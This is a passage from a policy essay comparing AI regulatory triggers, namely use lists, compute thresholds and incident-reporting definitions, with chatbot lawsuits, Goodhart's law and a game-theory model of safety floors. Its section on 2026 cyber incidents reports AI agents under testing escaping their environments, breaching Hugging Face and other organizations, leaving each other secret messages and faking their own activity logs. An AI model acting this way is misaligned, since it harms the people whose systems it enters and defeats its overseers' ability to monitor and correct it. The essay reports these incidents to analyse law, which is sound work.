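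*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why use-based rules suited earlier AI particularly well. A task-specific system, such as a credit-scoring model, does one job. Its developer trains it on past cases with known outcomes, tests it on cases held back from training, and usually knows who will use it and for what. Tools for hiring, lending and screening tenants all help people make decisions about other people, so they raise similar concerns about bias and explanation, which a single set of rules can address.

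General-purpose models have no such common purpose. One model can write a bedtime story, draft a contract and debug a program. Each use carries a different risk, such as unsuitable content in the story, invented legal citations in the contract or a security hole in the program. These uses share only technical features, such as the model's size and training compute. Wang and colleagues think this is why legislators settle on technical features, and call the resulting rules "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

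They also argue that companies can escape a rule about a technique by switching to another one. European legislation on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA methods, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which the rules did not cover. These cause random mutations, which can produce commercially useful traits. A rule about screening job applicants would still apply to an employer that replaced one kind of screening model with another.

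Wang and colleagues would keep technical triggers as a last resort, subject to three conditions: rules on uses must be impractical; the risk must be severe, plausible and attributable to the technology; and the rule's benefits must exceed its harms. A compute threshold aimed at catastrophic risk might meet these conditions, but one aimed at unfair hiring would not.

Annex III does cover some uses with a record of serious harm. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that led the government to resign in January 2021. The authority had used a self-learning risk model to select claims for closer checks. A similar system today would probably fall under the entry for deciding who is eligible for public benefits and who must pay them back.

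But the argument for regulating uses supports the list only as far as declared purpose matches real use. Frazier and Reddie's speed limit applies to how fast someone drives, and a rule based on the speed the manufacturer intended would work much less well. Wang and colleagues recommend targeting consequences as well as uses, but a list covers only uses. The EU has a reason to rely on declared purpose, since a maker has to know its duties before it sells anything and can't observe its customers in advance. Colorado avoids the problem by placing most of its duties on the company that makes the decision, which knows how it uses the tool.

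### What classification studies found

A list also has to be clear enough for companies to apply. The German initiative appliedAI tested this on 106 AI systems used in business in *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It classified 18 percent as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40 percent. The true share of high-risk systems in the sample was therefore between 18 and 58 percent, while the Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent across the market.

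The study used drafts of the Act from before legislators agreed on the final exemptions, and its sample was not meant to represent every AI system in Europe. Its result still suggests that a list of uses leaves many doubtful cases, the "penumbra" in Hart's example of a rule about vehicles in the park. Compute thresholds mostly avoid this weakness. The Commission tried to reduce the doubt by giving examples in its draft guidelines, which have 451 numbered paragraphs. It published the draft three months after the Act's deadline for the guidelines, 2 February 2026. Clearer guidance would reduce the 40 percent, but it can't show whether the systems on the list are the harmful ones. Neither can the appliedAI study, which measured only how easily people could classify the systems.

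New York City has had a narrower law in force since 2023. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish a yearly independent bias audit if they use an automated tool that substantially assists or replaces human judgment in hiring or promotion. For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants about such a tool.

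The law leaves each employer to decide whether its tool is covered, so these figures can't show how many employers broke it. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, might consider its tool not covered because recruiters make the real decision, or might be breaking the law. If only 20 of the 391 employers had covered tools, and all 18 published audits came from that group, the compliance rate would be 90 percent. If half had covered tools, it would be about 9 percent. The 18 audits are consistent with either rate, so the study calls the result "null compliance".

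In a December 2025 audit of the city's enforcement, New York State's comptroller re-examined 32 companies that city officials had already reviewed. The officials had found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors found at least 17 potential ones. The public, including the job applicants the law was meant to help, lacks the access needed for such a review.

The EU's registration duty solves part of this problem. A provider that claims the Article 6(3) exemption has to enter its system in the database, so outsiders can see the claim. The omnibus shortened the entry but kept the duty. However, a provider that decides its system matches no listed use doesn't register it. A researcher who finds no entry for a product can't tell whether the provider judged correctly, judged wrongly or never considered the question.

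### One chatbot, many purposes

A general chatbot makes this much harder, because its maker may describe it as a tool for almost anything. Under the draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the whole system becomes high-risk. A line in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this. For example, the exclusion fails if the terms forbid screening job applicants but an advertisement shows a manager using the chatbot to shortlist them.

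This prevents the most obvious evasion, but the result still depends on what the provider writes. A company that excludes every listed use clearly and consistently keeps its chatbot off the list, even if thousands of recruiters ignore the exclusion. Responsibility then falls on the recruiters' employers, because under Article 25 a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a provider. On a strict reading, a small firm whose office manager pastes twenty résumés into a chatbot and asks for the best five could have to meet the same risk management and technical documentation requirements as a software maker. Few such firms will know this, and regulators have little chance of finding them.

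Colorado's law has a similar difficulty. It excludes general-purpose language models that nobody has specifically configured or marketed for consequential decisions and whose usage policies forbid such decisions. An employer that breaks the policy by having a chatbot rank applicants could argue that the law doesn't cover the chatbot. The state might reply that instructing the chatbot to rank applicants counts as configuring it.

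The general chatbots in these examples are at least doing something on the list, but many people also use chatbots for purposes that are on no list and that the maker may not advertise. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With the 800 million weekly users the company reported that month, that is 1.2 million people a week. A tiny fraction of a general product's users can therefore outnumber all the users of a specialized one, though the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed these people, and it may have helped many of them.

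### The chatbot lawsuits

On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. Florida had sued it in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) summarizes the complaints. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped users with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI replies that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry. It also faces more than a dozen private suits.

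The best-known earlier cases concern Character.AI, whose users talk to invented or imitated characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of these characters. Other families also sued, including the parents of a 13-year-old girl in Colorado. The company and Google, also a defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle several of the cases, so no court decided whether the chatbot caused those deaths. The claims against OpenAI are also unproven. But the cases allege the kind of harm to health and safety that the AI Act's high-risk rules are meant to reduce, so it is fair to check which entry on the Act's high-risk list would apply if the same events happened in Europe.

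| Alleged harm | Nearest entries in Annex III | Why they probably don't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging delusions or suicide | Emotion recognition | Covers only emotions inferred from biometric data |
| Dangerous medical advice | Emergency patient triage; eligibility for public healthcare | The chatbot's maker offers it for neither purpose |
| Assisting violence | Assessing whether a person will offend | Covers tools for law enforcement authorities |

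The Act's wording on emotion recognition is open to interpretation, but the European Commission's draft guidelines specify that the way a person types counts as biometric data and the content of the text does not. A chatbot that inferred despair from a user's typing rhythm would therefore be on the list, while one that inferred it from the sentence "I don't want to be here anymore" would not. The sentence is surely better evidence of what will happen to the user. The distinction fits the entry's purpose, which is to protect people from intrusive analysis of their bodies and behavior, but that purpose has little to do with what the lawsuits describe.

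ChatGPT could still become high-risk if OpenAI's documents did not consistently exclude uses such as hiring. The draft guidelines would then put the whole system on the list, and OpenAI would have to manage foreseeable risks to health as well as the risk of biased hiring. A companion app offered only for friendship would stay off the list, so its maker would have fewer duties than OpenAI, even though people are most likely to confide in that kind of chatbot.

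Other parts of the AI Act may apply. The nine banned practices in the European Commission's *AI Act* include harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities, and age counts as a vulnerability. These bans can cover a system because of its effects, even if its maker didn't intend them. But the system must seriously distort someone's behavior, and it may be hard to prove that a chatbot did so when it mostly agreed with what a distressed user already believed. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but users of companion apps generally know this already.

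### Would adding companion chatbots close the gap?

The Commission has no power to add companion chatbots to the list, because companionship belongs to none of the eight areas. But it could probably satisfy the risk condition in Article 7, since lawsuits over teenagers' deaths are evidence of harm already caused, and young users are vulnerable because of their age.

Parliament and the Council could do so with a new law, and they can act quickly when they agree. The omnibus took less than eight months from proposal to adoption. Legislators used it to ban AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, but they did not change the eight areas.

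A new entry for companion apps would cover companies such as Character.AI, which openly offer companionship, but probably not ChatGPT, which OpenAI presents as a general assistant. Suppose companion apps have 20 million weekly users and 1 percent of them show signs of suicidal intent, a much higher share than OpenAI estimates for ChatGPT. That is 200,000 people, compared with 1.2 million on ChatGPT, so the entry would cover one in seven of the users at risk in this example.

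Legislators could define the entry by what a chatbot can do. California's SB 243, a separate 2025 law, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but excludes customer service bots. That definition can include a general assistant, whatever its maker calls it. But such a definition would be a new kind of trigger for Annex III, where nearly everything else depends on intended purpose.

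The duties would also need to change. The high-risk requirements include human oversight because they suit tools that help an official or a manager make a decision. A trained person can check a loan rejection before it is sent. Nobody can check every reply in a private chatbot conversation, though a company can watch for signs of danger and interrupt. American states have mostly written separate laws for chatbots. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026) lists such laws in New York, Colorado, Oregon, Georgia and Nebraska, and describes safeguards for minors, disclosures, and procedures for responding to users in danger as typical provisions. Colorado kept its chatbot law separate from its rewritten rules on consequential decisions, although it passed both in the same session.

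Redrafting the list to include companion apps would close part of the gap, because leaving them out was a drafting failure. General chatbots would still be a problem, because the list relies on the maker's description of a product, and users decide what a general chatbot is for. The list also grows only after people have recognized a harm, so the next harmful use of a general chatbot may again be one that nobody has named.

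The omnibus's ban on sexual images, which applies from 2 December 2026, extends beyond systems intended to produce such images to systems for which they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, if the provider has no adequate safeguards. A similar rule for chatbots could distinguish between a chatbot that reliably steers suicidal users toward help and one that encourages their plans. Rules based on compute, revenue or intended purpose cannot make that distinction. The chatbot rule would be harder to enforce than the image ban, because an inspector can recognize a forbidden image at a glance but might have to read months of conversation to judge whether a chatbot encouraged a user's suicide.

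## Did the 2026 cyber incidents fall under the laws meant for them?

One way to test a law is to start from an alleged harm and look for a rule that covers it. The chatbot lawsuits allowed this test of the AI Act's list. The cyber incidents of 2026 allow it for the laws on frontier models, since California, New York and Illinois all name autonomous cyberattacks among the dangers their laws address. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an outside investigation by METR report that in July 2026, OpenAI models under internal evaluation left their test environment and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets.

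The known damage was small, with five customer datasets accessed by the models, according to Hugging Face's findings as reported in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents' behavior was more worrying, because the San Francisco news site Mission Local reports that about 700 of them joined the attack and that METR found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs.

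Other companies had similar incidents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organizations during cybersecurity tests (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it, and an OpenAI agent breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government and then wrote to a general public inbox (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026).

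### Why California's reporting rule did not apply

California's Office of Emergency Services receives the incident reports that SB 53 requires. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

Two features of the law could explain this. The duty applies only to frontier models, so it does not cover a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, whatever that model does. The event must also be a "critical safety incident", which the statute defines in four ways.

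| Critical safety incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, causing death or injury | No known injury |
| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | Far below 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| A developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | Loss of control, but no known injury |
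| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The attack doesn't meet the first three definitions, even if every model involved was far above the compute threshold. It comes closer to meeting the fourth, because agents faked their logs. That definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, but this evaluation tested hacking skills, so a lawyer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The deception would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

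The emergency office seems to have had the definition in mind when its spokesperson told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

Anthropic's Sam McCandlish favored the other explanation in the statement that disclosed how much compute his company uses. He said that, according to California's report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, such incidents are out of scope because of the 10^26 threshold. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the state's Government Operations Agency published the report on 16 November.

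The state's summary of the report, the governor's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), calls for wider incident reporting and does not mention the compute threshold. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists wider reporting among the recommendations, but no change to the threshold. McCandlish may still be describing the report's diagnosis correctly, since a report can identify a cause without proposing to remove it. But the threshold can't be the whole explanation if the attack also falls outside the definition.

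It's also unclear whether the models were above the threshold. OpenAI attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model "comparable in scale to GPT‑5.6 Sol", but outsiders can't tell from this whether either model took more than 10^26 FLOP to train. The threshold may matter more for Anthropic's incidents, because most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 are below it.

The reporting duty applies only when both conditions are met, so correcting one may not be enough. If California only lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, OpenAI could still say it had nothing to report because nobody was hurt. If the state instead added every loss of control to the definition but kept the threshold, a developer whose model took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train would still not have to report one.

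State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. But SB 1047 had the same compute threshold, so if that threshold kept the attack out of SB 53, it would probably have kept it out of SB 1047 too. Wiener's claim is more plausible if the narrow definition kept the attack out of SB 53.

### A choice made in drafting

California legislators chose that definition deliberately. San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that they had weakened a duty to report hacking incidents so that it applied only when physical harm occurred. New York's bill at the time required a report even when serious harm was only possible. New York then adopted California's definitions, so its law, like Illinois's, would probably not cover a similar attack in 2027. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI breakout so far has clearly met the three states'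 shared threshold.

One argument for a high reporting threshold is that, with a lower one, a small state office could miss important reports among hundreds of trivial ones, and companies might spend time on paperwork instead of repairs. The California Assembly's analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Governor Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that the state had designed the law so that it could be updated as threats changed.

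However, the narrow definition fits badly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks before legislators adopt stricter rules. A rule that requires reports only after an injury produces little such evidence. OpenAI has told California's attorney general that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If none of those incidents injured anyone, the three injury-based definitions would have produced no reports. If all such incidents had to be reported, and four other developers each had as many, the state would have about 400 reports to read, a manageable number.

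Voluntary disclosure covered only part of what happened. California's complaint says that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 of the incidents, about a third. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, investigated the Hugging Face attack with OpenAI's permission and on its terms. Mission Local reports that OpenAI limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behavior in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded.

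### Europe and the unreleased model

The model involved probably met the EU's compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP, since a model on the scale of OpenAI's recent products very likely exceeds it. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Fischer and Presta report that the office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. The office could enforce the rules only from 2 August 2026, a few weeks after the attack, though the rules themselves had applied for a year. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

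Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Fischer and Presta think the Act arguably didn't cover it.

The disagreement is about what counts as a "serious incident". Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Unauthorized access to five datasets doesn't clearly fit any of these. The Commission's guidance also counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, which would cover the attack on Hugging Face. But the guidance doesn't bind the courts, so OpenAI could have disputed its duty to report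 instead of complying.

An incident that didn't breach another company's systems would be harder to count as a serious incident under the Act. California's complaint alleges that on 20 September an agent left its test environment during a training run and used an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes but let the run continue for another two hours. If that account is correct, it was a serious failure of control, but there was no obvious victim whose loss would meet the Act's definition.

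The Act's second weakness is that Article 2 excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider places it on the market. In its July 2026 update, OpenAI described the unreleased model in the attack as a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI could therefore argue that the Act's duties did not cover the prototype. That argument is weaker if one of the other models in the evaluation was already on the market. A future incident that involved only a prototype could fall outside the reporting duty, even if it did more damage.

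California's law covers unreleased models better, because a prototype can count as a frontier model. But a prototype that is never released needs no public transparency report. Large developers send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, which are confidential according to the digest of the California Legislature's *CA SB53*. These summaries cover risks the developer anticipates, so they don't replace a report of an actual incident.

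Many of the known incidents happened during testing or training, before the main release-based duties begin. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, Kara (2026) argues that reporting rules should explicitly include training, evaluation and internal use. Kara also points out that the European rules don't require an independent investigation, so other developers may learn little even from a reportable incident.

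### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack and other incidents. The state relies on two older bodies of law with no compute or revenue threshold. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that one claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about safety and allowed its agents into other people's systems. The other claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people.

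OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson points to the technical and independent reports that followed the attack and to stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the claims.

The lawsuit is evidence that an event can fall outside a state's AI reporting rule and still have legal consequences. But general law has limits. Bonta sued four months after the attack and has to prove that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, whereas a reporting duty would have brought the facts to the state within 15 days. The fines may also be small. The state seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court found one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities for each of 80 incidents, the fines would total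 $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). A court might count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and those remedies could matter much more than the fines.

Federal computer crime law fits these incidents poorly. As Fischer and Presta explain, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorization. Prosecutors would struggle to show that any person at OpenAI intended its agents to enter Hugging Face.

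### Attacks with cheap or resold models

People also used AI to attack computers on purpose. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. The attackers paired automated tools with cheap open models, or used illicitly resold access to other models.

Compute thresholds may miss many of the cheap open models, although a model that is cheap to run may still have taken a lot of compute to train. Even if a model is above the threshold, the duties fall on its developer. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can run the model on private hardware, where the developer can't see the requests or close an account. The revenue threshold can also exempt the developer, as with the open-weight company whose model earned money only for others. The high-risk list doesn't cover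 hacking, and a criminal has no reason to declare an intended purpose.

With resold access, the model still runs on computers that its developer or a hosting company controls. If the developer is large, it may already meet both thresholds in the state laws. The developer can also look for suspicious patterns of use and block accounts. But the safety framework that the states require concerns catastrophic risk, and most of these attacks are probably much too small to qualify. If criminals carried out 400 attacks that each cost the victim $3 million, the losses would total $1.2 billion, but no single attack would come near the $1 billion threshold for catastrophic risk.

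The states' definition also leaves out some larger attacks. It covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a person directs throughout would fall outside that category even if it cost $2 billion. Ordinary computer crime law applies more easily to that person, who acts intentionally, but is harder to apply to agents that break into a system nobody told them to enter. It also places no duty on the developer to make the next attack harder.

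Europe's planned reporting rules for high-risk systems may have a similar problem with small or connected events. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) objected that the Commission's draft guidance assumed that one system causes one incident on one occasion. Harm that builds up over many attacks or arises from several systems reacting to each other doesn't fit that assumption.

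The UK agency's advice was about defense. It found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This illustrates the distance problem, because a government that wanted fewer successful attacks like these might achieve more by getting hospitals and small companies to update their software than by adjusting the definition of a frontier model.

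The benefit of good security practice depends on how many organizations adopt it. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10,000 attacks would succeed in a year against badly protected organizations, and that good practice would stop 95 percent of them. If half of the organizations adopted it, 5,250 attacks would still succeed. If a quarter did, 7,625 would. A rule for developers that cut the number of attacks by 30 percent would leave 7,000, so it would prevent more attacks than adoption by a quarter of organizations but fewer than adoption by half. The agency's finding therefore doesn't make rules for models pointless. The agency could also judge only the attacks it had seen, and stronger models may find flaws that have no fix yet.

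### Which of these misses could a redraft cure?

| Miss | What redrafting could do |
|---|---|
| SB 53 omits most losses of control that injure nobody | Cure it, by adding them to the definition |
| The 10^26 FLOP line may exclude the models involved | Cure it for a time, until better training methods reopen the gap |
| The EU definition doesn't clearly include cyber breaches | Cure it, by putting the Commission's reading into the Act |
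| EU duties may not extend to a prototype under test | Cure it, by covering testing and internal use |
| Criminals buy resold access to a developer's model | Help, by requiring stricter checks on customers |
| Criminals run open models on their own hardware | Little, once they have the weights |
| Victims have weak defenses | Nothing, as long as the rule concerns models |

The laws missed the Hugging Face case mostly because of how they were drafted. Newsom had already ordered state agencies in September to work out how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The autumn attacks are better evidence of a structural mismatch, because their causes lie largely with criminals and victims, who aren't bound by rules for developers.

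The gap created by the compute threshold is the hardest to classify. To require safety frameworks, legislators need some feature that identifies dangerous models in advance. A duty to report an incident begins after the event, when the developer already has direct evidence of what its model can do. California could therefore drop the threshold for reports of serious losses of control and keep it for everything else. This would add little work for small developers unless they had something to report.

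Such a duty would still depend on developers noticing what their agents do. OpenAI describes learning of one incident involving its models only because Irregular, an outside testing company, notified it. A developer that keeps poor logs would have fewer incidents to report than one that watches its agents closely, so the number of reports would be an unreliable guide to which company is more dangerous.

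## What happens once companies know where the line is?

Legislators publish thresholds so that companies can work out in advance which duties apply to them. A company can also use them to arrange its work so that the duties don't apply. If enough companies do this, a threshold that once covered the right products will stop doing so.

This is one form of Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote, in the context of monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. The more familiar wording, about measures that become targets, came later, and *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern.

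### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms that people tend to lump together. Its examples mostly involve wind speeds and school tests, but each mechanism also occurs in regulation.

Regressional failure comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a road agency installs cameras at the junctions that had the most crashes last year. Some of those junctions aren't especially dangerous and just had a bad year. If chance accounts for half of the variation between junctions, a junction with 20 more crashes than average last year will probably have only about 10 more than average next year, even if the camera does nothing. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. A compute threshold has the same problem, since some models have among the highest totals only because their developers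 used compute inefficiently.

In the extremal version, a relationship fails outside the range in which people observed it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators used credit ratings to help set how much capital a bank needed. The ratings of mortgage securities relied heavily on data from years when American house prices were rising. Banks bought large amounts of highly rated securities, partly because the rules made them cheap to hold. Many of the ratings proved far too optimistic when house prices fell across the country.

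Causal failure happens when the regulator changes the measure without changing what it was meant to indicate. Patients who leave the hospital early are usually healthier than those who stay, but a rule that sent everyone home after three days would not make anyone healthier. Similarly, if a government capped every training run at 10^26 FLOP, the strongest developers would all train at the cap, and compute would no longer show whose model was the most capable.

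The fourth version, adversarial failure, involves other people with their own goals. French officials in colonial Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, assuming that each tail meant a dead rat. Rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed.

Only adversarial failure depends on people reacting to the measure. The other three can make a compute threshold a poor match for danger even if no developer has read the law, so a poor match doesn't by itself show that anyone is gaming the rules.

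How much harm this does depends on the errors in the measure. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it sets back the true goal. They prove that which form applies depends on how common very large errors are, so the strong form is more likely when a measure is occasionally wrong by a huge amount than when it is often wrong by a little.

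### Avoidance and ordinary cost-cutting

Suppose two developers each plan a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and both end up using 9 × 10^25, just below the American threshold. One cut its run after its lawyers explained the duties that apply above the threshold, the other after its engineers found a more efficient method. A regulator who saw only the totals couldn't tell which developer had which reason.

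The first developer stayed below the threshold to avoid the law, while the second did so to save money. Telling the two apart requires knowing what each would have done without the law, which is hard to observe, but the distinction matters because they call for different remedies. A legislature can discourage avoidance by making the duties increase gradually with compute, so that a developer gains little by stopping just short of a threshold. This would not affect the second developer, which would use less compute anyway. In that case, the legislature can only move the threshold or choose a different trigger.

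For many developers, saving money on computation is probably a much stronger motive for cutting a training run than avoiding compliance costs. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 estimate of $70 million for 10^26 operations, cutting a run from 1.2 × 10^26 to 9 × 10^25 operations saves $21 million. If the required transparency report costs $500,000 to prepare, the saving on computation is about 40 times the saving on compliance. The developer would want to cut the run anyway if the model was still good enough to sell.

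### French firms with 49 employees

Economists have measured avoidance most carefully in rules that depend on firm size. In France, many labor laws begin to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Firms of that size had to set up a works council to represent staff, for example. French firms bunch just below the line, with many more at 49 employees than a smooth distribution of sizes would predict.

Suppose, for simplicity, that everyone earns the same wage and the rules cost 2.3 percent of the whole payroll once a firm reaches 50 people. Hiring the fiftieth employee then costs one wage plus 0.023 × 50, or 1.15, more wages. That is more than twice the cost of hiring the forty-ninth, so an owner who would otherwise have grown to 51 or 52 people may prefer to stay at 49.

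Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, used data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 to estimate what the rules cost. They began with a standard economic model in which better managers run larger firms. Without a size rule, the model produces a smooth range of firm sizes. With the rule, some firms stay just below 50 employees, while larger firms pay the extra cost and hire fewer people than they otherwise would. They found the cost that made the model best match the real distribution of firm sizes, then used the model to calculate what the economy would look like without the rules.

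They estimated that the rules were equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labor. The estimated loss to the economy was 3.4 percent of GDP if wages were as inflexible as they usually are in France, and 1.3 percent if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, followed by large firms. Small firms gained because they were exempt from the rules and faced less competition from larger firms for workers.

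The evidence for bunching is stronger than the estimate of its cost to the economy. In the abstract of an earlier version of the study, which used data from 2002 to 2007, Garicano and colleagues put the loss below 1 percent of GDP if wages are flexible and above 5 percent if they are rigid. The difference comes from assumptions about wages, which can't be tested by counting firms at each size.

Ordinary cost-cutting can't easily explain a cluster of firms at 49 employees, because it might just as well leave a firm with 43 or 56. But a spike in official records doesn't show whether firms really hired fewer people or only recorded fewer. Both are ways of avoiding the rules, but only hiring fewer people changes the size of the firm.

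### A model of two firms and a safety floor

A rule can also change the behavior of a company that it doesn't cover. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, used game theory to study an upstream developer that makes a general model and a downstream firm that adapts it for one market, such as software for doctors. Either firm can make the final product safer, at a cost. The game has four steps:

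1. A regulator announces a safety floor, meaning a minimum level of safety, for one or both firms.
2. The upstream developer decides how much to invest in performance and safety, or walks away.
3. The downstream firm sees what it has received and decides how much to add, or walks away.
4. The firms sell the product and split the revenue in a fixed proportion. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

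Each firm's profit is its share of the revenue minus the cost of its own investment. That cost rises with the square of the investment, so doubling the investment quadruples the cost.

A simpler version leaves out performance. Let *u* be the safety that the upstream developer provides and *s* the safety of the finished product, so that the downstream firm adds *s* − *u*. Suppose that revenue equals *s* and each firm gets half:

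- upstream profit = *s*/2 − *u*²
- downstream profit = *s*/2 − (*s* − *u*)²

Without a rule, each firm invests until a little more safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Both firms stop at 0.25, so the product's safety is 0.5 and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625, or 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires the downstream firm to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, which is below the 0.5 the market already provides. The upstream developer can now stop investing in safety, and the downstream firm then has to provide all 0.4 itself. The downstream firm earns only 0.2 − 0.16, or 0.04, but it would earn nothing by not selling. The upstream developer earns 0.2, more than before, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

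The upstream developer gains from this strategy only because the floor guarantees that the downstream firm will supply the missing safety. Without the rule, if the upstream developer provided no safety, the downstream firm would add only its usual 0.25, and the upstream developer would earn 0.125.

In this simple game, the rule backfires when the floor is below the level the firms would reach without it and the upstream developer earns more by cutting back than by continuing as before. The developer earns more by cutting back if half the floor is more than 0.1875, so every floor between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires. A floor of 0.3, for example, is too low to change anything.

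The table compares four rules. Laufer and colleagues worked out the first and last rows, and the middle two come from applying their formulas to other floors.

| Rule | Upstream provides | Downstream adds | Final safety | Upstream profit | Downstream profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Downstream floor of 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Downstream floor of 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
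| Upstream floor of 0.5, downstream floor of 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict safety floor on the downstream firm alone makes the product safer. The upstream developer also provides slightly more safety than it did without a rule, because otherwise the downstream firm would abandon the deal. But the downstream firm only breaks even. With calibrated floors on both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than they did without regulation.

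The firms could in principle agree to invest 0.5 each without being told to. But the downstream firm moves last. Once the upstream developer has invested, the downstream firm earns more by adding 0.25 than by keeping its promise, and the upstream developer can foresee this. Regulation makes the promise credible, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why companies sometimes ask for regulation.

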